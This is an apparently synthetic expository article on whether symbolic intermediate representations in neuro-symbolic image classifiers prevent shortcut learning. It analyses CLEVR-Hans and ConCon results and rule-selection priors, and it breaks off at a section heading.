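# Neuro-symbolic models under confounding: do symbolic intermediate representations prevent shortcut learning?

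## Confounders, shortcuts and models that reason over symbols

A neuro-symbolic model classifies an image in two steps. A neural network, called the perception module, turns the pixels into a symbolic list of objects, each with named attributes such as "large", "gray" and "cube". A reasoning module then predicts the class from that list. An ordinary neural network predicts the class directly from the pixels, and it is well documented that such networks pick up coincidences in their training data and fail when those coincidences no longer hold. Many researchers expect the symbolic list to guard against this, but whether it does depends on conditions they usually leave unstated.

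### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and confounders

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), a survey that tries to give the field one set of definitions, starts from the task of predicting a target feature from input features. Some inputs are relevant to the task as its designer intends it. A correlation between the target and any other input is spurious, however strong it is. In the survey's running example, the task is to sort birds into waterbirds and landbirds by the birds' own characteristics. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background correlates with the label but is irrelevant to the task. That correlation exists in the world, while others arise from how people collect data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, so the background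 would be relevant if the goal were to sort birds by habitat.

A shortcut is a decision rule that rests on such a correlation. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many separate failures under that name. They defined a shortcut as a rule that works well on the training data and on test data from the same source, but badly on data that differ systematically. One of their examples is a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Combined with each hospital's pneumonia rate, this gave reasonably good predictions until the classifier was tested on scans from new hospitals.

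The word "confounder" has two meanings. In causal inference it means a common cause of two variables. A bird's body and abilities cause both where it lives and which label it gets, so the bird's characteristics are the confounder and the background is one of their effects. Machine-learning researchers often use the word for the background itself. Steinmann and colleagues advise against this, but researchers working on neuro-symbolic models still use the word in this looser sense, for an attribute that accompanies a class in the training data but is not part of what defines the class.

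Color-MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, is about the simplest example. In the training set each digit has its own colour, and in the test set the colours are shuffled or inverted. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) trained a small convolutional network (the standard type for images) on it and got 100% accuracy in training and 23% on the test set. With fully random colours, a rule based on colour alone would score about 10%, so the network had perhaps learned a little about shape, but not much.

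They then looked at a zero that had the colour of the training set's nines and that the network had classified as a nine. They used Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map over the image regions that contributed most to a prediction. The map covered the digit, so the network was using the right part of the image. But the map could not show whether the network was using colour or shape, because both occupy the same pixels.

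### Why a high test score cannot expose a shortcut

Researchers usually test a model by shuffling the available data, training on one part and testing on the rest, so both parts come from the same distribution. If each digit always has its own colour in that distribution, a model that reads colour and one that reads shape will give the same answer on every image, and more data from the same source will never separate them. Geirhos and colleagues show this with images of stars and moons. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three features could therefore distinguish them: shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A three-layer network learned location, so it easily classified new images of the same kind but fell to random guessing when the positions changed.

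Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the validation and test sets of real benchmarks often contain the same spurious correlation as the training set, so average accuracy overstates how well a model generalises. When the validation set does contain counterexamples, there may be too few to choose reliably between models.

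Comparing a model's accuracy on two splits can expose a shortcut: a confounded split, in which the confounder accompanies its class, and an unconfounded split, in which that link is broken. The confounding gap is accuracy on the confounded split minus accuracy on the unconfounded split, in percentage points. For the Color-MNIST network it is 100 − 23 = 77 points. The gap is only indirect evidence of a shortcut. It will look small if only a few classes have a confounder. It can also arise without any shortcut in the final decision, if the unconfounded images contain combinations that the perception module handles badly.

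Networks often settle on a shortcut even when the intended rule fits just as well, partly because labels give an image's class but not the reason for it, and partly because training tends to find the easier rule first. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this second tendency for a small case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a string of *d* values, each +1 or −1. The true label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two values differ and −1 when they match, so neither value helps on its own. The third value, x₃, equals the label in a share 1 − λ of the examples. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent (many small adjustments that each lower the error) learns x₃ first, and exponentially fast. Once the network uses x₃ to classify most examples correctly by a wide margin, learning slows and the true rule stays suppressed.

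If λ shrinks fast enough as *d* grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where x₃ agrees with the label and to 0% on examples where it disagrees. This happens with roughly as much data as would have been enough to learn the true rule without x₃. With a constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule too, though it retains x₃. A steady supply of counterexamples therefore seems to help, but fully confounded training data contain none.

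Shortcuts can be detected in a trained model, but not consistently. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five spurious correlations in sound data, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The detection method described three of those clearly but the fourth, wind, only vaguely as a continuous sound. It produced no false positives. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) counts spurious correlations as a significant open problem for current interpretability methods. In robotics, research on shortcuts has only recently begun, according to *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026). A model whose structure ruled out shortcuts from the start would be valuable, which is the appeal of symbolic intermediate representations.

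### One image through a neuro-symbolic model

Suppose an image shows a large gray metal cube, a large red rubber cylinder and a small blue metal sphere, and that its class is "contains a large cube and a large cylinder". Scenes like this come from CLEVR, a widely used set of computer-rendered images of simple solids. In the model that Stammer and colleagues built, the image enters at 128 by 128 pixels and convolutional layers turn it into a grid of feature vectors. A component called slot attention gathers the grid into ten vectors, or slots, ideally one per object, with the spare ones left empty. A small classifier then reads the attributes off each slot, which gives a table (the real one also has coordinates):

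| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | gray | metal | cube |
| 2 | large | red | rubber | cylinder |
| 3 | small | blue | metal | sphere |

The reasoning module takes these rows and outputs the class. A concept is any entry that can appear in the table, such as "gray". The model's vocabulary is the set of attributes and relations the symbols can express.

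Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the component that finds the objects. The slots start as random vectors. In each round the module computes a match score m(i, j) between every image location i and every slot j, and converts the scores into shares:

a(i, j) = exp m(i, j) / Σₗ exp m(i, l)

The sum runs over the slots, so the attention weights at each location add up to one, and a slot can gain weight at a location only if other slots lose it. Each slot then computes a weighted average over the locations, and a small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's previous value. Three rounds are usually enough for the slots to settle on separate objects. All slots share the same network weights, so any slot can bind to any object, and a trained model can use extra slots for scenes with more objects than the training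 scenes had.

Locatello and colleagues tested only artificial scenes and expected difficulties with complicated backgrounds and textures. Slot attention has since become a mainstream method. *QASA* (2026) lists the main extensions, including one that handles real photographs better because it learns to reconstruct a pretrained network's features instead of raw pixels. But *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still describes existing versions as overly sensitive to low-level features and weak on contours and shapes. This is a concern if every later step relies on the table being correct.

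The rows of the table have no natural order, so reordering them should not change the class. *Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network for this kind of input, which Stammer and colleagues use as their reasoning module. Each layer updates every row with a mix of all the rows, weighted by how well pairs of rows match. After a layer or two, the row for the cube can carry the information that the scene also contains a large cylinder. A learned query vector then combines the rows into a single summary, and a last layer turns the summary into class scores. Lee and colleagues proved that the design can approximate any function that does not depend on order, so it can represent either "a large cube and a large cylinder" or "a large gray cube and a large cylinder".

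People can also write the reasoning module's rules themselves. In the driving example from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and training adjusts only the perception module. Inductive logic programming instead learns explicit rules from the data by searching for logical rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method in which labelled examples serve as cases for and against a classification, and formal argumentation over those cases determines how each new image is classified. A neural network over the symbols, such as the set transformer, also learns its rule, but stores it in weights that nobody can read directly.

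Whether the rules are learned from data or supplied by people affects where a shortcut can form. Learned rules can include a confounder. Supplied rules prevent this, but a perception component trained only through the class labels can still attach the wrong meaning to a concept and get the labels right, which Marconato and colleagues call a reasoning shortcut. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) likewise found that perception networks trained through a supplied program memorised biases of the dataset.

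### The argument for protection

Papers often claim, mostly in general terms, that symbols make models more robust. *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) traces the renewed debate about symbols partly to deep learning's "surprising lack of robustness". *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022) lists generalisation beyond the training distribution among the field's goals. *Towards Cognitive AI Systems* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents neuro-symbolic AI as a way to "enhance interpretability, robustness, and trustworthiness". *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) more cautiously calls it "a plausible solution" to problems that include failure outside the training domain. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) also describes what the approach "promises", but adds that provable guarantees are still at an early stage.

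In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) test models that predict human-named concepts from an image, then predict the label from those concepts. In one experiment on spurious correlations, they paired bird species with backgrounds in training and changed the pairings in the test. The concept models did better than standard ones. Several species share each concept, so each concept appears against several backgrounds and correlates less with any one background than the species label does. Koh and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts.

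Spelled out in full, the argument that symbols protect against a shortcut needs four premises:

1. The confounder is not in the vocabulary.
2. The perception module reports each concept correctly, whatever else is in the scene.
3. Nothing but the concepts reaches the reasoning module.
4. Among the rules that fit the training data, the reasoning module picks the intended one.

The first three premises are enough to make the shortcut unavailable, even without premise 4. If *h* is the perception module and *g* is the reasoning module, the prediction for an image *x* is g(h(x)). Suppose two images *x* and *x′* differ only in the confounder, for example the same bird in front of water and in front of trees. The vocabulary has no word for the background, so the correct list of concepts is the same for both. Perception is correct, so h(x) = h(x′). The reasoning module receives only the list, so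 g(h(x)) = g(h(x′)). The prediction therefore cannot depend on the background, regardless of the training data or how *g* learned its rule.

This is a narrower result than robustness. The prediction may still be wrong, for example because the vocabulary lacks a concept that the class requires. Another concept in the vocabulary may also happen to occur with the class, which would make it a second confounder that the proof does not cover.

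Correct perception is also hard to achieve, as is a channel that carries only the named concepts. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trained several models to tell odd digits from even ones when all the odd digits were green, then tested them with the colours reversed. Every model's perception network failed. When given the correct digit by hand, the best model reached about 90% accuracy, so most of its errors came from perception. The channel can leak if concepts are passed as numbers. The difference between a value of 0.93 for "cube" in one image and 0.88 in another may carry information that no word in the vocabulary expresses. Stammer and colleagues rounded shape, size and colour to the single most likely value, which leaves much less room for leakage.

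Premise 1 can fail even when perception is perfect and the channel is sealed. In CLEVR-Hans, a set of confounded scenes built by Stammer and colleagues, every training image of the class contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and the large cube is always gray. "Gray" is in the vocabulary, and the perception module correctly writes it into the table. The rules "a large cube and a large cylinder" and "a large gray cube and a large cylinder" then agree on every training image and every held-out image from the same source. Because the data can't distinguish them, the result depends on premise 4, that is, on which of the fitting rules the reasoning module selects.

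There is evidence that reasoning modules use such concepts when they have them. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) gave two kinds of concept model both bird and background concepts for the waterbird task, and both relied on the backgrounds. Retraining on the bird concepts alone raised accuracy in the worst-performing groups, by about 13 points for the simpler, linear model. This fix worked because the experimenters already knew which concepts were confounders and could remove them from the vocabulary.

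## The CLEVR-Hans experiments: a confounder the symbols can express

CLEVR-Hans tests a case where premise 1 fails because the vocabulary includes the confounder. Stammer and colleagues generated the scenes with the CLEVR software, so they could choose which attribute accompanied which class. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's reactions.

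### Class rules and confounders

The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes, two of them with a confounder:

| Class | Rule | Training and validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is always gray | the large cube has a random colour |
| 2 | a small sphere and a small metal cube | the small sphere is always metal | the small sphere is metal or rubber |
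| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | no confounder | no confounder |

Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images. The validation images serve as the confounded split because they have the same confounders as the training images. The test images are the unconfounded split. The extra objects in a scene can be almost anything that does not complete another class's rule. A large gray cube can therefore appear in an image of class 2 or 3, but never together with a large cylinder.

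CLEVR-Hans7 keeps these three classes and adds four with more complicated rules. One requires a small cyan object in front of two red ones, and in training the cyan object is always a cube. Another requires at least five small objects, including a green, a brown and a purple one. The third requires three spheres in the left half of the image, and the fourth requires three metal cylinders in the right half. Stammer and colleagues count four of the seven classes as confounded, but by their descriptions only three contain an attribute that changes between training and test (the gray cube, the metal sphere and the cyan cube). The fourth confounded class is presumably the one with three spheres, since a tenth of its images also contain the three cylinders. But that proportion is the same in every split, so it cannot contribute to the gap in the same way as the other three confounders.

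In most earlier datasets of this kind, the confounder sits in its own part of the image. Decoy-MNIST, for example, adds coloured spots to the corners of pictures of digits, so a network can avoid the confounder by ignoring the corners. The cube's gray colour, like the colours in Color-MNIST, occupies the same pixels as the shape, so no choice of image region can separate the two. Stammer and colleagues confirmed this by giving a convolutional network the outlines of the relevant objects and penalising it when its heat maps highlighted other regions. The heat maps improved, but test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 rose only from 70.34% to 70.77%.

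### Results of ordinary training

The main comparison is between a convolutional network and the neuro-symbolic model described above, which uses slot attention for perception and a set transformer for reasoning. In ordinary training, the models are trained only to predict the class labels. Stammer and colleagues trained each model five times from different random starting weights and kept the version with the lowest validation loss from each run. The validation images are confounded too, so this selection could not favour the intended rule.

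| Dataset | Model | Confounded split (%) | Unconfounded split (%) | Confounding gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | convolutional | 99.55 | 70.34 | 29.21 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | neuro-symbolic | 98.55 | 81.71 | 16.84 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | convolutional | 96.09 | 84.50 | 11.59 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | neuro-symbolic | 96.88 | 90.97 | 5.91 |

The neuro-symbolic model's gap is a little over half the convolutional network's on both datasets. That is still large for a model with nearly perfect validation accuracy, and Stammer and colleagues conclude that the model is not resilient against confounders.

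Nearly all of the accuracy lost on CLEVR-Hans3 comes from class 1, where the gray cube is the confounder. The neuro-symbolic model scored 52.98% on the test images of class 1 and 81.71% overall. Because the classes are equally large, the overall accuracy is the average of the three class accuracies, so the other two classes must average (3 × 81.71 − 52.98) / 2 ≈ 96.1%. If the model's accuracy on confounded images was 98.55% for every class, class 1 accounts for about nine tenths of the total drop.

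The 53% score also suggests that the reasoning module treated gray as one piece of evidence among several, not as a strict condition. CLEVR objects come in eight colours, so a model that required a gray cube would recognise only about one in eight class 1 test images, or 12.5%. If the actual model classified all of those correctly, it also classified correctly about 46% of the images with a cube of another colour. A set transformer can learn to use gray this way because it adds up weighted evidence, whereas an explicit logical rule either includes gray as a condition or leaves it out.

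The class 1 score also varied a lot across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. The runs used the same images and pretrained perception module and differed only in their random seed. This is roughly the variation one would expect if more than one rule fits the data and small random differences in training determine which one the model learns.

The metal sphere did much less harm than the gray cube. Classes 2 and 3 average 96.1%, so even if class 3 scored 100%, class 2 scored at least about 92%. A model that required the sphere to be metal would have missed around half of the class 2 test images. The convolutional network also had trouble with the gray cube but not with the metal sphere. Stammer and colleagues don't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that half of all CLEVR objects are metal, so a metal sphere is weak evidence for any class, whereas a large gray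 cube is rare outside class 1.

Some of the loss may also be due to perception. Stammer and colleagues assumed that the perception module was nearly perfect, but a version of the model that they had corrected with feedback scored 91.31% on the test set with the predicted symbols and nearly 100% with the true ones. Perception errors therefore lowered that version's accuracy by several points, and probably lowered the uncorrected model's accuracy too.

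### Why the gap is smaller with seven classes

Stammer and colleagues found that all their models classified the three shared classes better after training on CLEVR-Hans7 than after training on CLEVR-Hans3. They suggest this is because parts of one class's rule may appear in images of other classes. With seven classes, more images outside class 1 contain a large gray cube, so gray is weaker evidence for class 1.

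This explanation fits the class 1 score above, but it assumes that the model treated the gray cube as evidence by itself. The rule "a large gray cube and a large cylinder" still fits every training image in CLEVR-Hans7. Images with a gray cube but no large cylinder don't contradict that rule, so the extra classes wouldn't help a learner that searched for exact rules.

Much of the shrinkage also comes from averaging over more classes. If the three shared classes had lost as much accuracy as before and the four new ones had lost none, the gaps would have been 3/7 of their former size, or 12.5 points for the convolutional network and 7.2 for the neuro-symbolic model. The measured gaps were 11.59 and 5.91. The extra images probably helped, but most of the apparent improvement would have appeared without them. Gaps are therefore hard to compare across datasets with different numbers of classes,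 and accuracy on each confounded class would be a better measure.

### Symbols, or extra supervision?

The two models differed in several ways besides their use of symbols, so the symbols may not account for all of the 12-point reduction in the gap on CLEVR-Hans3.

The most important difference between the two models is their earlier training. Stammer and colleagues first trained the perception module on the original CLEVR images, with labels for the attributes of every object. Colour and shape vary independently in those images, so the module's training data included large cubes in every colour, and it learned from the labels to report the two attributes separately. The convolutional network got no attribute labels and had to learn from the class labels alone which properties of a scene mattered. It was also a shortened version of ResNet34, a standard network, because Stammer and colleagues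 had removed the last six convolutional layers to get finer heat maps.

The models also differ in that one divides the scene into objects before classifying it and the other does not. And the "reasoning module" is itself a neural network, trained by gradient descent like the convolutional one. What is symbolic about the model is the format of the table in the middle. Four controls would help to separate these effects:

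- **Attribute labels without symbols.** Train a convolutional network to predict the object attributes on the original CLEVR images, then train it further on the CLEVR-Hans classes. If its gap fell to around 17 points, the labels would explain the improvement.
- **Attribute labels and objects without symbols.** Keep the pretrained slot attention module but pass the set transformer its raw slot vectors, with no conversion into named attributes.
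- **Objects alone.** Use slots from a module that never saw an attribute label.
- **Symbols without unconfounded data.** Train the perception module with attribute labels, but only on confounded scenes.

Two later studies come close to the third control, though neither was designed to run it. In *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (Teoh, Glocker and colleagues, 2025), one baseline classifies images directly from the slot vectors, without naming any attributes. On CLEVR-Hans3 it scored 87.90% on the confounded split and 88.76% on the unconfounded one, so its accuracy did not drop. The other baseline, ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, fell from 93.11% to 60.93%. Taken at face value, this suggests that dividing the scene into objects is enough to prevent shortcut learning, and that naming their attributes adds nothing.

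The same study's main model, OCEAN, is a game in which two agents take turns picking slots until they agree on a class. It works on slots of the same general kind as the slot classifier's, yet it fell from 78.50% to 52.58%. Teoh and colleagues attribute the drop to the slots, which mix size, colour and shape in a single vector, so that the agents could not tell the attributes apart once the usual combinations no longer held. But the slot classifier used the same kind of vectors and lost nothing. The difference may come from how much of the input each model used, since OCEAN's agents decided after picking only about two slots. Because two classifiers on similar slots had gaps of about 0 and 26 points, a 12-point difference between two entirely different architectures is hard to attribute to any one part of them.

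*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) learns discrete symbols without attribute labels. Its perception module divides each object's slot into blocks, ideally with one for colour, one for shape and so on. It then clusters the vectors that appear in each block across many unlabelled images, and uses the number of the nearest cluster as the block's symbol. A set transformer classifies the scene from these symbols. The test used an easier version of CLEVR-Hans3 in which each rule concerns a single object, with the large cubes of class 1 again always gray in training. Accuracy fell from 99.22% to 79.29%. The same kind of model scored above 95% on a version without the confounder, so the task's difficulty does not explain the drop.

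The reasoning module could therefore still use gray when its symbols were learned without labels, just as it could with labelled ones. Without results from a convolutional network on the same easier version, we can't tell whether the unlabelled symbols narrowed the gap. I would treat the gap as well established and the size of the benefit from symbols as unknown.

### A rerun in 2025, and two models with almost no gap

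In October 2025, de Olim Gaul and colleagues ran the neuro-symbolic model again, reusing pretrained weights for its perception module and training a new set transformer. They compared it with two models that reason by formal argumentation. SAA-CBR is their own case-based method, and OC-NAL is an earlier system that learns explicit logical rules with exceptions. Their results on CLEVR-Hans3 were:

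| Model | Confounded split (%) | Unconfounded split (%) | Confounding gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuro-symbolic model from 2021 | 98.86 | 82.43 | 16.43 |
| SAA-CBR | 75.59 | 75.13 | 0.46 |
| OC-NAL | 66.87 | 68.76 | −1.89 |
| ResNet18 | 59.02 | 48.71 | 10.31 |
| slot attention with a small neural classifier | 55.00 | 52.97 | 2.03 |

The first row closely matches the original gap of 16.84 points, so a second group has replicated that finding. De Olim Gaul and colleagues take the next two rows as a sign that argumentation learns more general rules that do not depend on the confounders.

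A small gap at low accuracy is weak evidence for this. On the confounded split, the intended rule and the shortcut both give the right answer, so a model that had fully learned either one would score close to 100%. OC-NAL got a third of those images wrong, so it had learned neither properly. Accuracy can drop on the unconfounded split only to the extent that the model was relying on the shortcut to get answers right, so a model that guesses has no gap. OC-NAL came close to guessing on a version of CLEVR-Hans7 with one class removed, where it scored 15.57% on the confounded split and 15.75% on the unconfounded one. Guessing among six classes would give 16.7%. One reason for OC-NAL's low accuracy is that its rule learner could handle only ten examples per class.

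SAA-CBR scored 42 points above guessing on the confounded split of CLEVR-Hans3, so its accuracy could have dropped a lot on the unconfounded split, but it barely did. Argumentation may not be the reason. Before reasoning, the method combines attributes into larger features, such as "large cube" or "small metal cube", and selects the useful ones. If it selects "large cube", the reasoning module never receives that cube's colour, so its symbols can in effect no longer express the confounder. Without this step, test accuracy fell from 75.13% to 54.68%. Separate scores for class 1, or pairs of images that differ only in the colour of the cube, would show whether SAA-CBR ignores gray. The model with the 16-point gap was still 7 points more accurate than SAA-CBR on the unconfounded split.

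The neural baselines are too weak to support a comparison. ResNet18 reached only 59% on the confounded split, compared with 99.55% for the convolutional network of Stammer and colleagues and 93.11% for the ResNet18 of Teoh and colleagues. A network that cannot fit the easy split has probably been trained badly, so its test score is weak evidence of what such networks can do. De Olim Gaul and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy on this task appears to require either some form of symbolic reasoning or much larger models. However, the slot classifier scored 88.76% on the same test set without any symbols, which is evidence against that conclusion.

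Low accuracy also limits what we can learn from newer kinds of model. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025) turned each CLEVR-Hans3 class into a yes-or-no task with 20 labelled example images. InternVL3-8B, a small open model that takes both images and text, scored 48.3% when prompted directly, compared with 50% for guessing.

### ConCon: when the shortcut replaces the rule

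In CLEVR-Hans, the shortcut adds a condition to the intended rule, which is that the large cube must also be gray. *Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) introduces the ConCon dataset, in which a shortcut can replace the rule altogether. Each scene has four CLEVR objects, and an image is positive if it contains a sphere and a small cube. Each of the three tasks has its own confounder. In the first task, every positive image also contains a blue object and no negative image does. The confounder is a metal object in the second task and a large object in the third.

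In one of the two versions, called "disjoint", a confounder appears only in the positive images of its own task. The rule "anything blue, metal or large" therefore sorts every training image correctly without reference to spheres or cubes. On unconfounded scenes, the rule would classify nearly every image as positive and score about 50%. A random object has none of the three attributes with probability 7/8 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.22, so four random objects all lack them in only about one in 400 scenes.

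Busch and colleagues trained the 2021 neuro-symbolic model and a ResNet18 on all three disjoint tasks together. Both scored over 99% on the confounded test images, but on the unconfounded ones the neuro-symbolic model scored 50.7% and the ResNet18 50.0%. The neuro-symbolic model had the same advantages as before, including a perception module pretrained with attribute labels on the original CLEVR images, and Busch and colleagues describe its symbols as perfectly accurate. None of this helped, because premise 4 failed. The reasoning module chose its rule no better than the ResNet18 did.

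In the "strict" version, a confounder may also appear in the images of the other tasks, including the negative ones. A blue object is then a reliable sign only within the first task. Write *g* for the intended rule, c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the three confounders, and *r* for the rule that the model learns. Busch and colleagues show that any *r* that fits all three tasks must satisfy

g ∧ (c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ c₃) ⇒ r ⇒ g ∨ (c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ c₃)

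In words, *r* must accept every image that satisfies the intended rule and contains at least one confounder. It may accept an image that breaks the intended rule only if all three confounders are present. *r* can still differ from *g*, because roughly a third of random scenes contain a blue, a metal and a large object, and the training data don't determine whether *r* accepts those that break the rule. But any alternative must include the intended rule and add something to it, so the intended rule is now the simplest one that fits the data.

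Trained on the three strict tasks together, the ResNet18 scored 95.7% on unconfounded images and the neuro-symbolic model 70.8%. This reverses the order found on CLEVR-Hans, but it is not clear evidence against symbols, because part of the gap has nothing to do with confounding. Even when Busch and colleagues trained on unconfounded images, the neuro-symbolic model reached only 80.33%, against 96.96% for the ResNet18. A rule like "a sphere and a small cube" should not be hard to learn from a correct table of four objects, so either the set transformer was poorly suited to the task or the symbols were less accurate than described.

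The order of the training data also mattered. When the strict tasks came one after another, with no access to earlier images, both models ended at about 50% on unconfounded scenes. With a store of 100 earlier images to revisit, the neuro-symbolic model reached 61.2% and the ResNet18 only 51.0%. When the models kept all the earlier images and added each new task to them, the neuro-symbolic model scored 69.9% and the ResNet18 72.6%. The ResNet18's score was still 23 points lower than when it trained on everything at once, although it had seen the same images by the end.

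## Choosing among rules that fit the training data equally well

In the CLEVR-Hans and ConCon experiments, different rules fitted the training images equally well, and a set transformer often learned the wrong one. Whether another kind of learner would do better depends on which of the fitting rules it tends to learn, and we can work out much of this by analysis before turning to results.

### Two rules, one set of labels

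This example has five training scenes and one scene that appears only at test time, all with correct symbols. The general rule is "a large cube and a large cylinder", and the gray rule is "a large gray cube and a large cylinder".

| Scene | Objects | Class 1? | General rule | Gray rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large gray cube, large red cylinder | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | large gray cube, large blue cylinder, small green sphere | yes | yes | yes |
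| 3 | large gray cube, small red cylinder | no | no | no |
| 4 | large blue cube, small gray sphere | no | no | no |
| 5 | large gray sphere, small gray cube, large green cylinder | no | no | no |
| 6 (test) | large blue cube, large red cylinder | yes | yes | no |

Both rules classify all five training scenes correctly. They give different answers only on scene 6, and the training set contains nothing like it. Scene 4 has a large cube that isn't gray, but both rules reject the scene because there is no large cylinder next to the cube.

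The scenes outside class 1 still rule out several other rules. Scene 3 rules out "a large gray cube" as the whole rule. Scene 5 rules out "a large gray object and a large cylinder" and "a gray cube and a large cylinder", which are as short as the general rule, and "a cube and a large cylinder", which is shorter. If a rule may only require attributes of up to two objects, only the general rule and the gray rule remain.

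Bayes' theorem shows what more data of the same kind would do. Write *r* for a rule and *D* for the labels of *n* training scenes:

P(r | D) = P(D | r) P(r) / Σ P(D | r′) P(r′)

The prior P(r) is the weight a learner gives the rule before it sees any labels. The likelihood P(D | r) measures how well the rule predicts them. Suppose each label is wrong with probability ε. A rule that fits all *n* labels then has likelihood (1 − ε)ⁿ, and both of our rules do, so

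P(general | D) / P(gray | D) = [(1 − ε)ⁿ / (1 − ε)ⁿ] × [P(general) / P(gray)] = P(general) / P(gray)

The likelihoods cancel for every *n*, so the posterior odds between the two rules equal the prior odds, whether after five scenes or after the 9,000 training images of CLEVR-Hans3.

This calculation takes the scenes as given and measures only how well each rule predicts the labels, which is how classifiers normally learn. A learner that also modelled how the scenes were sampled could do worse. If it treated the class 1 images as a random sample of all the scenes that satisfy the rule, then under the general rule the large cube should be gray in about one image in eight, because CLEVR has eight colours. Ten gray cubes in ten images would then favour the gray rule by a factor of 8¹⁰, or about a billion to one. This inference is reasonable, since in many settings such a coincidence would mean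 that gray mattered. It misleads here only because the designers of the dataset put the coincidence there deliberately. The general rule is "correct" because people intended it, and the training images don't record that intention.

### How quickly counterexamples separate the rules

A counterexample to the gray rule is a class 1 image whose large cube has another colour. The general rule gives its label a probability of 1 − ε and the gray rule gives it ε, so each counterexample multiplies the odds in favour of the general rule by (1 − ε)/ε. With ε = 0.05 that factor is 19. Even a learner that starts out favouring the gray rule by 100 to 1 changes its mind quickly:

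| Counterexamples | Odds, general to gray | Probability of the general rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.19 | 16% |
| 2 | 3.61 | 78% |
| 3 | 68.6 | 98.6% |

If the labels contain no errors, a single counterexample is enough to rule out a rule that depends on the cube's colour. If one class 1 image in a hundred had a cube of another colour, the 3,000 CLEVR-Hans3 training images for that class would include about 30 counterexamples. A learner that weighed rules in this way would therefore have needed only a tiny flaw in the confounding.

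The Bayesian learner above responds to the number of counterexamples, whatever their share of the data. Gradient descent instead trains a network to reduce its average error over all images, so a few counterexamples among thousands of ordinary images hardly change the direction of training. For instance, LaBonte and Muthukumar's network could keep using its shortcut even though the data still included some counterexamples.

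### When a preference for short rules helps

The usual prior in rule learning favours short rules. A simple version halves the prior with every added condition, so P(r) is proportional to 2^(−|r|), where |r| is the number of conditions. The general rule has four conditions (large, cube, large, cylinder) and the gray rule has five, so the odds are 2 to 1 for the general rule. A learner that averaged over all the fitting rules would still give the gray rule a third of the weight. A learner that keeps only the best rule will pick the general rule every time, even when the margin is small.

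If instead every class 1 scene contains something gray and no other scene does, the one-condition rule "something gray" fits every label. The same prior now favours this shortcut by 2³, or 8 to 1, and a learner that keeps the single best rule will always choose it. The "disjoint" tasks of ConCon have this structure. In the first task, "something blue" needs one condition, while the intended rule, "a sphere and a small cube", needs three.

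A preference for short rules protects against a confounder that only adds a condition to the intended rule, but it works against the intended rule when the confounder identifies the class by itself. Which case applies depends on the data, and someone who doesn't know what the confounder is usually won't know which case they are in.

In ConCon, the number of conditions a shortcut needs can also change when tasks are added. A learner trained on all three disjoint tasks together can't use "something blue" alone. It needs "something blue, or something metal, or something large", which has three conditions, the same as the intended rule. In logic programming, each alternative is a separate rule with its own conclusion. If conclusions count towards length, the shortcut has length six and the intended rule has length four, so a learner that prefers shorter rules would choose the intended one. This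 is a calculation, not an experimental result, but it suggests that a rule learner might pass a test on which both of Busch and colleagues' networks did no better than chance.

A rule's length also depends on the vocabulary. CLEVR-Hans models normally represent colour and shape as separate attributes, so leaving out the colour makes a rule shorter. If the perception module instead combined them into one symbol, such as "gray cube", the gray rule would need one symbol for the cube, while the general rule would need eight alternatives, one for each colour. A preference for short rules would then favour the shortcut, even with the same images. Whoever designs the vocabulary therefore chooses part of the prior, perhaps unintentionally.

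### What gradient descent prefers

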